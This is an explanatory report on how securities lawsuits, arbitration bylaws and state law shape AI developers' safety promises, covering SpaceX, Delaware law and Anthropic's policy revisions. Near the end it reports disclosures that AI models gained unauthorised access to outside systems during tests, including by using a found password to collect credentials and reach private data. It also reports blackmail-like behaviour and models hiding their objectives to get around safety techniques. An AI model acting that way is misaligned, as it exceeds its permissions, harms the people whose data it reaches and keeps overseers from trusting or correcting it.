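| Failed oversight, in a derivative suit | Delaware Court of Chancery, with no minimum holding | Texas Business Court, with a 3% holding |

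Only federal courts can hear claims under the Securities Exchange Act, including fraud claims under Rule 10b-5. The Business Court would have to refuse to hear a fraud claim, which would send it to arbitration. Manesh thinks SpaceX designed the bylaws to produce this result, because the clause looks like an ordinary choice of court. The class-action ban also has its strongest legal support for this claim, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly enforced such bans in arbitration agreements.

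If the false report inflated the price by $8 a share, an investor with 100 shares lost $800. Hiring an economist to prove it would cost many times that. A fund with 500,000 shares lost $4 million and might pursue a claim, but an award would compensate only that fund. The public might learn little about the missing tests, because the bylaws require the parties to file any court papers about the award under seal where the law allows.

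State courts can hear Section 11 claims, so a claim over a false statement in the prospectus would probably stay in the Business Court. There the class-action ban has no arbitration clause to support it, and the Securities Act restricts agreements that waive investors' rights under the Act. Investors could also argue that the ban is unconscionable (grossly unfair) or contrary to public policy. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the few courts that have considered a class-action ban without arbitration disagree on whether it is valid, and no appeals court has settled the question under Texas law. A false safety statement in the prospectus would therefore give SpaceX's investors their best chance of suing as a class.

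A shareholder who couldn't meet the 3% threshold couldn't bring an oversight claim, even with evidence that directors knowingly let xAI break the law. A group that did meet it would sue under Texas law, which presumes that directors of listed companies acted properly, and could not rely on *Caremark* as binding precedent. Other shareholders can't realistically vote the directors out either, because Musk has about 85% of the votes.

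These rules don't bind government agencies. The SEC could still sue SpaceX over the false statement, and California's attorney general could enforce SB 53 if xAI had broken its safety framework.

### How the SEC and Texas made this possible

A company can't sell shares in an IPO until its registration statement takes effect, and it normally asks the SEC to bring that date forward. For decades the SEC refused such requests from companies that required shareholders to arbitrate securities claims. A lawyer writing for Consumer Finance Monitor recalls that about thirty years ago, SEC staff made a savings institution remove an arbitration requirement before it could sell shares.

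On 17 September 2025 the SEC announced that a clause requiring investors to arbitrate would no longer, by itself, keep the agency from accelerating a company's registration to sell shares to the public. It reasoned that the Federal Arbitration Act generally requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, so its own role was to make sure companies disclosed them. The SEC did not decide whether any particular clause was valid or whether state law allowed it.

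Four months earlier, in May 2025, Texas had enacted Senate Bill 29 (SB 29). The law lets Texas companies choose the court for internal disputes, waive jury trials and set a minimum stake of up to 3% for shareholders who bring derivative suits. It also protects directors' good-faith decisions and narrows shareholders' access to company records. Musk had moved SpaceX from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after losing a Delaware case over his pay at Tesla.

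Chatman (2026), in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance*, sees a broader difference between the two states. Delaware lets companies write many of their own rules, but a judge can still stop them from using those rules unfairly. Texas is moving towards enforcing any terms that its statutes permit and the company has disclosed to investors. SpaceX has adopted nearly every option SB 29 offers.

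### Whether a Delaware company could do the same

Most large US AI developers are Delaware corporations, and Delaware does not let bylaws keep claims about directors' duties out of its courts. An Anthropic shareholder who accuses the directors of ignoring safety risks can therefore sue in Delaware.

It is less certain whether company rules can keep federal securities claims out of court. Section 115(c) of Delaware's corporation law took effect on 1 August 2025, about seven weeks before the SEC changed its policy. It lets a company limit where shareholders bring claims that are not about its internal affairs, as long as shareholders can still use "at least 1 court in this State". An arbitrator is not a court, so most commentators, including Manesh and SEC chairman Paul Atkins, think the section rules out mandatory arbitration.

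Gavril and Tsui, in *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses for Federal Securities*, disagree. They are lawyers at Freshfields, one of the firms named on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, though their article is not about Anthropic. They note that the section never mentions arbitration, and make three main arguments:

- **Capacity.** Section 115(c) covers shareholders "acting in their capacity as stockholders". An investor can sue for fraud after selling every share, so Gavril and Tsui think the investor sues as a buyer of securities and the section doesn't apply.
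- **Separate contracts.** Another part of Delaware's law, Section 122(18), lets a company make contracts with its shareholders even if the terms conflict with Section 115.
- **Federal law.** The US Supreme Court has struck down state laws that prohibit arbitration of a particular type of claim. If Section 115(c) does that, the Federal Arbitration Act overrides it.

Bylaws bind people as shareholders, so if the capacity argument is right and investors bring fraud claims in some other capacity, it is less obvious why a bylaw should bind them. Gavril and Tsui could answer with *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), in which the Delaware Supreme Court let companies use their charters to require Securities Act claims to be filed in federal court. The argument about separate contracts would be stronger against a large fund that signed one than against someone who bought shares on Nasdaq.

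The argument from federal law is the most serious threat to Section 115(c). Delaware could reply that the section doesn't single out arbitration, since it would also forbid a bylaw that sent every securities claim to a court in Texas. It could also argue that a state may decide what goes into the bylaws of companies it creates. But the Supreme Court has been very protective of arbitration, so a company willing to fund a long appeal would have a real chance of winning.

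A Delaware company might also try banning class actions while still letting investors sue in court, because Section 115(c) restricts only where investors sue. But no arbitration clause would support that ban, so it would be as vulnerable as SpaceX's ban is for prospectus claims.

### Whether other companies have followed

Few companies have adopted mandatory arbitration clauses like SpaceX's. *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, an October 2026 opinion article by Natalia Renta in Chief Investment Officer, counts more than 330 IPOs in the year after the SEC's announcement. Only SpaceX's included such a clause. Zion Oil & Gas, which was already listed, added one to its bylaws in December 2025.

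Renta thinks the numbers may show that companies regard the clauses as risky and bad for business. Delaware law could also be part of the explanation, since a company that believes the clauses are illegal there has a reason to leave them out. A better test would be how many new Texas companies could have adopted the clauses but didn't.

No other AI developer had followed SpaceX when Renta's count ended, before Anthropic listed in November. Tesla, which develops self-driving technology, had adopted the 3% rule and a jury waiver more than a year before SpaceX's listing. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware corporations, so whether either could enforce an arbitration clause would depend on how the dispute over Section 115(c) is resolved. OpenAI could avoid that dispute by reincorporating in Texas before it lists, but it would first have to deal with its agreement with Delaware's attorney general.

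### The argument over class actions

Companies complain mainly that class actions force them to settle weak claims. Suppose investors demand $400 million over a false safety statement, and the developer thinks it has a 90% chance of winning at trial. Its expected loss is $40 million, and defending the case might cost another $15 million. It would be sensible to settle for $50 million, even though the developer would probably have won. Gavril and Tsui call such settlements "extortionate" and argue that arbitration would let companies defend individual claims on their merits.

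This problem is real, but judges already dismiss many weak cases before it arises. The suits over Tesla's self-driving claims and CrowdStrike's testing, for example, both ended without a payment. The criticism is strongest for claims that survive a motion to dismiss but would fail at trial.

Pension funds answer that most investors' claims are too small to bring alone. If 100,000 people share that $400 million loss equally, each has lost $4,000, which is too little to justify paying a lawyer and an economist to recover it. The class-action ban would stop these people from suing, whether the developer had made an honest mistake or invented its test results. Renta puts investors' recoveries from securities class actions at about $100 billion over the past 30 years.

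Large funds are better able to sue individually. Some did so against BP after Deepwater Horizon, and funds with millions at stake could probably do the same against SpaceX if they had strong evidence. Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* argues that even large funds would face prohibitive costs, but Deminor has a commercial interest in investor claims.

Supporters of SpaceX's approach also argue that investors who dislike the terms can refuse to buy. Before the IPO, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California pension fund CalPERS objected to what they called a "novel and extreme governance structure". Governance Intelligence's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026) reports their warning that index funds would have to hold SpaceX once it joined the index. Chatman, who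 is sympathetic to letting investors choose, accepts that this is the pension funds' strongest point, since a saver whose retirement fund tracks an index has not really agreed to arbitration.

### Mass arbitration and the first court challenge

SpaceX's ban on class actions could backfire if thousands of investors each start an arbitration. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits’ Orbit So Easily* (2026) warned that the company could face an impractical number of cases. SpaceX normally pays the arbitrators and the administrative fees, so each case would add to its costs.

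Under SpaceX's bylaws, if shareholders file more than three claims over the same conduct within three years, all but the first must wait until the first is resolved. The company and the remaining shareholders must then try to negotiate, and a shareholder who can't reach a deal may have to wait at least another 90 days. SpaceX, which otherwise pays all the arbitration fees, also pays only part of them in these cases. If a case cost $10,000 to arbitrate, an investor with an $800 claim might owe $5,000, which SpaceX would refund only if the investor won on every claim. An investor who brought a frivolous claim could also owe SpaceX's legal costs.

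These terms would deter most small investors, so a large number of small claims seems unlikely unless law firms agree to pay the fees. A few hundred claims from funds are more plausible. SpaceX could afford them, but it might win some and lose others over the same sentence about safety testing. An arbitration award binds only the investor who brought the case, whereas a class settlement would normally end nearly all the claims at once. The D&O Diary also warns that shareholders may sue over the restrictions, arguing that directors breached their duties by adopting them.

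The lawyers who spoke to Law360 in July 2026 were certain that someone would challenge SpaceX's rules in court. No court appears to have ruled on them yet. A judge would have to decide whether buying a share counts as agreeing to arbitrate, whether the class-action ban is enforceable without arbitration, and whether the rest of the bylaws remain valid if one part is invalid. The first investor to sue SpaceX over a false safety statement may spend years arguing about where to bring the case before anyone considers whether xAI ran the test.

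## Whether the risk of being sued makes companies promise less

Judges tend to dismiss suits over vague statements like "safety is our priority" and are more willing to allow suits over specific ones like "we test every model before release". This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements, so investor lawsuits could leave the public with fewer promises specific enough to enforce. But the threat of a suit can also push companies to disclose more, and AI developers have had reasons other than lawsuits to weaken their safety frameworks.

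### What a specific promise costs and earns

Suppose a listed AI developer is choosing between a vague promise ("we take biological risks seriously") and a specific one ("we test every model for biological-weapons risks before release"). An investor lawsuit over the vague promise has a 95% chance of being dismissed, and one over the specific promise has a 50% chance. A dismissed case costs the company $4 million in legal fees, and one that isn't dismissed costs $200 million, including the settlement. These figures are invented.

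On average, a suit over the vague promise then costs $13.8 million (95% of $4 million plus 5% of $200 million), and a suit over the specific one costs $102 million. The company must also estimate how likely a suit is, which depends on whether it runs the tests. The table uses a 5% chance of a suit over five years for a company that sometimes skips tests, and 1% for one that almost never does.

| Company | Expected cost of the vague promise | Expected cost of the specific promise | Extra cost of being specific |
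| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sometimes skips the test | $0.7 million | $5.1 million | $4.4 million |
| Almost never skips it | $0.1 million | $1.0 million | $0.9 million |

The specific promise also has benefits. A bank or hospital may choose a developer that commits to particular tests, just as SolarWinds' customers wanted answers about its passwords. A safety researcher may accept a job for the same reason, and a regulator may ask fewer questions. If those benefits are worth $3 million over the five years, the reliable company should make the specific promise and the careless one should stay vague. In this example, the risk of a suit mostly discourages promises that a company is likely to break.

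That result depends on how much a lawsuit could cost. A 1% fall in a trillion-dollar company's share price wipes out $10 billion, so a surviving case could cost far more than $200 million. If it cost $5 billion, making a specific promise would cost even the reliable company about $22 million, and the company would need much larger benefits to justify the promise. Its lawyers may also be more cautious than these figures justify, because they would be blamed for a lawsuit but get little credit for a new hospital customer.

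### Evidence from what companies tell investors

Researchers have mostly studied earnings forecasts, which US companies publish voluntarily. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) examined 523 computer and drug companies before and after Congress created the safe harbour in 1995. In the first year afterwards, more of the companies published forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger among companies at greater risk of being sued. But the safe harbour applied to all listed US companies at once, which left no unaffected group of them for comparison, so the technology boom may explain some of the increase.

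*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) covered 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 and found that the companies gave investors less information after being sued. The safe harbour evidently did not reassure them. But the lawsuit may not be the only cause, because a company whose share price has just collapsed may also have less confidence in its own forecasts.

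Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted "universal demand" laws, under which a shareholder must always ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) compares companies whose state had changed its law with companies whose state had not, which was possible because the states acted in different years. After the change, companies published more forecasts, filed more voluntary reports with the SEC and wrote longer discussions of their results.

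In *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*, Donelson, Kettell, McInnis and Toynbee (2022) later cast doubt on this approach. They tested whether universal demand laws had reduced derivative suits and found no good evidence that they had. If the laws did not change the risk of being sued, something else probably explains the extra disclosure.

Two other teams found the opposite pattern. *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (Houston, Lin, Liu and Wei, 2019) compares companies whose risk of being sued rose or fell because of three legal events with similar companies that were unaffected. Companies published more forecasts when their risk rose and fewer when it fell. The effect came mainly from forecasts of bad news.

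In 2010, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* that investors could not use Rule 10b-5 to sue over shares they had bought on foreign exchanges. The ruling reduced the risk of class actions for foreign companies with some shares listed in the United States. *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure* (Naughton, Rusticus, Wang and Yeung, 2019) reports that these companies then disclosed less.

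| Study | Legal risk | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Johnson and colleagues | Fell after the 1995 Act | More forecasts |
| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Investors had just sued | Less information |
| Bourveau and colleagues | Expected to fall under state laws, but may not have | More forecasts and voluntary reports |
| Houston and colleagues | Rose or fell after three legal events | More forecasts when it rose, fewer when it fell |
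| Naughton and colleagues | Fell after *Morrison* | Less voluntary disclosure |

The risk of being sued affects optimistic forecasts and warnings differently, which explains much of the disagreement among studies. An optimistic forecast gives investors something to sue over if it proves wrong. An early warning protects the company, because fewer people buy at an inflated price and the later fall is smaller. A company that fears lawsuits should therefore make fewer optimistic forecasts and issue more warnings. Studies that count both together can find that lawsuit risk either reduces or increases forecasting, depending on which kind dominates their sample.

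Until 2005 the SEC did not require companies to describe their risks in annual reports, although a company needed meaningful warnings to rely on one part of the safe harbour. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2016) reports that, as expected, companies at higher risk of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more from year to year and used more readable language. Companies at lower risk partly caught up after the SEC made these descriptions compulsory.

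None of these studies covers safety promises, and earnings forecasts are an imperfect comparison. Investors learn within months whether a company met its forecast, but they may never learn whether it tested a model for biological-weapons risks, so the company has less reason to fear being caught. Still, the research suggests that fear of investor suits should lead AI developers to make fewer firm commitments and give longer, more candid warnings.

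### Companies that stopped publicising climate goals

Climate targets resemble safety promises more closely than earnings forecasts do, because they are voluntary and describe conduct years ahead. In 2022 the consultancy South Pole surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 12 countries and reported that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their science-based climate targets, a practice called "greenhushing". But these companies may fear activists, journalists or politicians as much as lawsuits.

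Canada provides clearer evidence that legal risk can silence companies. In June 2024 it changed its competition law to require companies to support environmental claims about their business using internationally recognised methods. From a year later, private groups could also seek permission to bring cases. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers with a plan to reach net zero by 2050, promptly removed almost everything from its website and social media after the law changed, and blamed uncertainty about the new rules.

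In 2025, Royal Bank of Canada also mentioned the law when it dropped its target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, but it added that it might not have measured some of this finance properly. In that case, the legal risk helped investors by leading the bank to withdraw a number it could not fully support. The government nevertheless concluded that the law was discouraging some companies' environmental work, and in November 2025 it proposed removing parts of the law.

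American companies have also retreated from climate commitments, but the effect of legal risk is harder to isolate there. Six of the largest US banks left an international net-zero alliance around the start of 2025, as Donald Trump prepared to return to office and Republican officials threatened companies over climate policy. Political pressure would explain their departure even without the risk of investor lawsuits.

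### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put the required safeguards in place. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only commitment in the document that bound the company.

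Anthropic revised the policy three times over the next 20 months. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic of quietly removing several commitments, including one to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic narrowed another of these commitments, on protection against insiders at ASL-3, in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was about to miss its own standard.

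The largest change came with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, this version removed the pause commitment outright. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry recommendations, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It gives two reasons:

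- **Competition.** If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.
- **Uncertainty.** Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or which safeguards will be enough.

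Anthropic's current wording ranges from firm to very loose. The company says it "will maintain or improve" its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, and it lists several, including bug bounties and filters that block dangerous answers. It "expects" to meet the industry standard for such models but does not guarantee it. The goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are "not hard commitments", although it promises to grade its progress publicly. It has also kept some commitments that apply only if it is confident that competitors are doing the same.

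Opinions differ on how much this weakens the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic now has "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because it decides for itself whether its safety case is good enough. He notes that Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky thinks the new version effectively preserves the policy's goals. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who thinks the policy was weak from the start because it concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already cause.

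### Whether lawsuits explain the change

Anthropic may have had a legal motive. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare for a listing, and the firm is named on the cover of the registration statement Anthropic filed ten months later. A company planning to sell shares to the public would want to remove a promise it no longer expected to keep.

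The timing fits that theory badly. Anthropic announced a $30 billion private share sale on 12 February 2026, twelve days before it published version 3.0. Rule 10b-5 covers private sales, so lawyers worried about the pause commitment would have wanted to withdraw it before the sale. Anthropic may have told those investors privately about the coming change, but there is no public evidence that it did.

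Anthropic's replacement for the pause commitment is even harder to explain as legal caution, since a lawyer trying only to minimise lawsuits would have dropped the pause and added nothing. The company now has to publish Risk Reports on the dangers of its current models, how it reduces them and whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Because these reports describe the present, internal records that contradicted one would give investors a much stronger claim than they ever had over the pause.

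OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar changes. In its original Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would deploy a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it replaced this with a test of whether its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Its conditions for doing so included confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly and keeping its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

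Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a second in February 2025. In the second, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that it might not adopt them unless others adopted similar ones. The third version, in September 2025, went further in some respects by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

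| Developer | Status when it added a competitor condition | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | February 2025 |
| OpenAI | Private | April 2025 |
| Anthropic | Private, planning to list | February 2026 |

If the risk of securities suits were the main reason companies weakened their safety promises, Alphabet should have behaved differently from OpenAI, because only Alphabet had public shareholders who could bring a class action. But within about a year, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made their promises depend on what competitors do. Competition is the most obvious thing the three had in common, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave it as their reason. However, three companies are a very small sample, and a company would rarely announce that it had weakened a safety promise on its lawyers' advice. Internal emails might reveal other reasons.

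Developers' growing experience explains some of the remaining changes. In 2023 nobody had much experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities, so detailed promises about future tests were partly guesses. But experience can't explain why a developer would make its safeguards depend on what competitors do, since the developer learns nothing new about the danger of its own model from a competitor's release.

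### How Anthropic words its risks

Anthropic's registration statement, which took effect on 18 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), shows the clearest signs of legal drafting. Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to word it carefully because Section 11 covers it.

Anthropic's warnings to investors are unusually long. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 for SpaceX.

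Anthropic also describes what it has achieved more cautiously in the filing than on its website. On its Transparency Hub, it calls its Long-Term Benefit Trust "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". In the registration statement, it writes that the trust "is intended to operate as" such a body. If an investor later showed that a trustee was too close to management, the website's statement would be false, but the filing's would still be true as long as Anthropic had meant the trust to be independent.

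Anthropic says on its website that it tests new models thoroughly before release. It tells investors that its models may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Both statements can be true, but an investor who sued over the first would have to explain why the second did not put them on notice of the risk.

The section on catastrophe is more evasive. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic as writing that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that advanced AI could threaten humanity. Nobody could prove that sentence false, because people have raised those concerns, and the wording does not commit Anthropic to any view of how large the danger is. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been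 more direct elsewhere and put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

However, Anthropic is specific about things that have already gone wrong. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and reached a person's private information. Anthropic also admits that models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Nolan reports that the company says models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, which may make its measurements of their behaviour less reliable.

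The Ninth Circuit's rulings against Alphabet and Facebook encourage those admissions, and fear of litigation has plausibly given the public more information here. In September 2026, Amodei broadly accepted the safety concerns of a researcher who had resigned in protest. Lansing similarly argues that he could hardly have denied them, since a draft filing described the same dangers.

Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as quoted by Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. In the passages Lansing reproduces, Anthropic also says that regulators have used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than "less transparent competitors". These warnings are direct evidence that the company has considered the risks of speaking openly, but they don't show that it has withheld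 anything as a result. Their length suggests that it decided disclosure was safer.

The warnings still can't replace a promise. Chakravorti notes that they describe harm to the public mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic, and that the company's public benefit disclosures describe its efforts more than its results. An investor who learns that safety measures may fall behind can pay less for the shares, but someone who owns no shares only learns about the danger, without any commitment from Anthropic to address it.

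### Laws that limit vagueness

Companies can choose to say nothing only while disclosure is voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and New York will soon require the same. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore could not respond to lawsuits by deleting everything they have published, as the Pathways Alliance did.

A developer can still publish a vague framework, and SB 53 may even encourage this. A developer that promises six tests can break the law by skipping one, but it would have much more freedom if it promised only "appropriate testing." This is a stronger reason to be vague than the fear of an investor suit, because California's attorney general can act even if the share price hasn't fallen.

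Anthropic's choice to keep its voluntary promises separate from its compliance framework may partly reflect the risk of being sued. It published the framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and rewrote the voluntary policy two months later. The voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. Anthropic says it wants the voluntary policy to stay focused on the most important measures.

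Anthropic's compliance framework is in some ways broader than its voluntary policy, but it should be narrower if the law were simply making the company cautious. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation.

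A likely reason is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. It requires a signatory's framework to address four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold two months after the code appeared. A rule that specifies the subjects a company must cover therefore leaves less room for vagueness than one that only requires it to publish something.

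### Replacing a promise the company would not keep

A weaker promise may also be more honest. If Anthropic had decided by early 2026 that it would never pause alone, leaving the 2023 wording in place would have misled everyone who relied on it. Lawmakers might have thought that Anthropic was already committed to pausing voluntarily. In its current policy, Anthropic usefully informs anyone drafting a law that it has no such commitment, and adds that outside bodies should probably decide which developers' safety arguments are good enough.

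The threat of an investor lawsuit gives an AI developer a reason to admit that it has stopped following a safety promise, though it can't make the developer keep the promise. Suppose a developer stops following a promise in March. If it says so in April, anyone who buys shares afterwards knows the truth. If it keeps the old wording until a newspaper reports the change in October, people who bought shares between March and October may have a claim.

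Promising less has a drawback, because a promise can change what a company does before anyone has to enforce it. Anthropic calls its earlier policy a "forcing function", meaning that public goals pushed its staff to finish safety work they might otherwise have delayed. It counts this among the policy's successes. A promise to pause may have put more pressure on those staff than a promise to publish a grade. Nobody outside the company can measure the difference, but by Anthropic's account, some of the policy's value came from being hard to escape.

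Being open about weakening a promise also doesn't help people who have already acted on it. Mowshowitz says that many had relied on Anthropic's old promise when making important decisions. Someone who bought the company's shares in November 2026 could read the weaker policy first, but a researcher who joined in 2024 because of the pause commitment had decided before that policy existed. Securities law gives that researcher no remedy unless they also bought shares because of the commitment.
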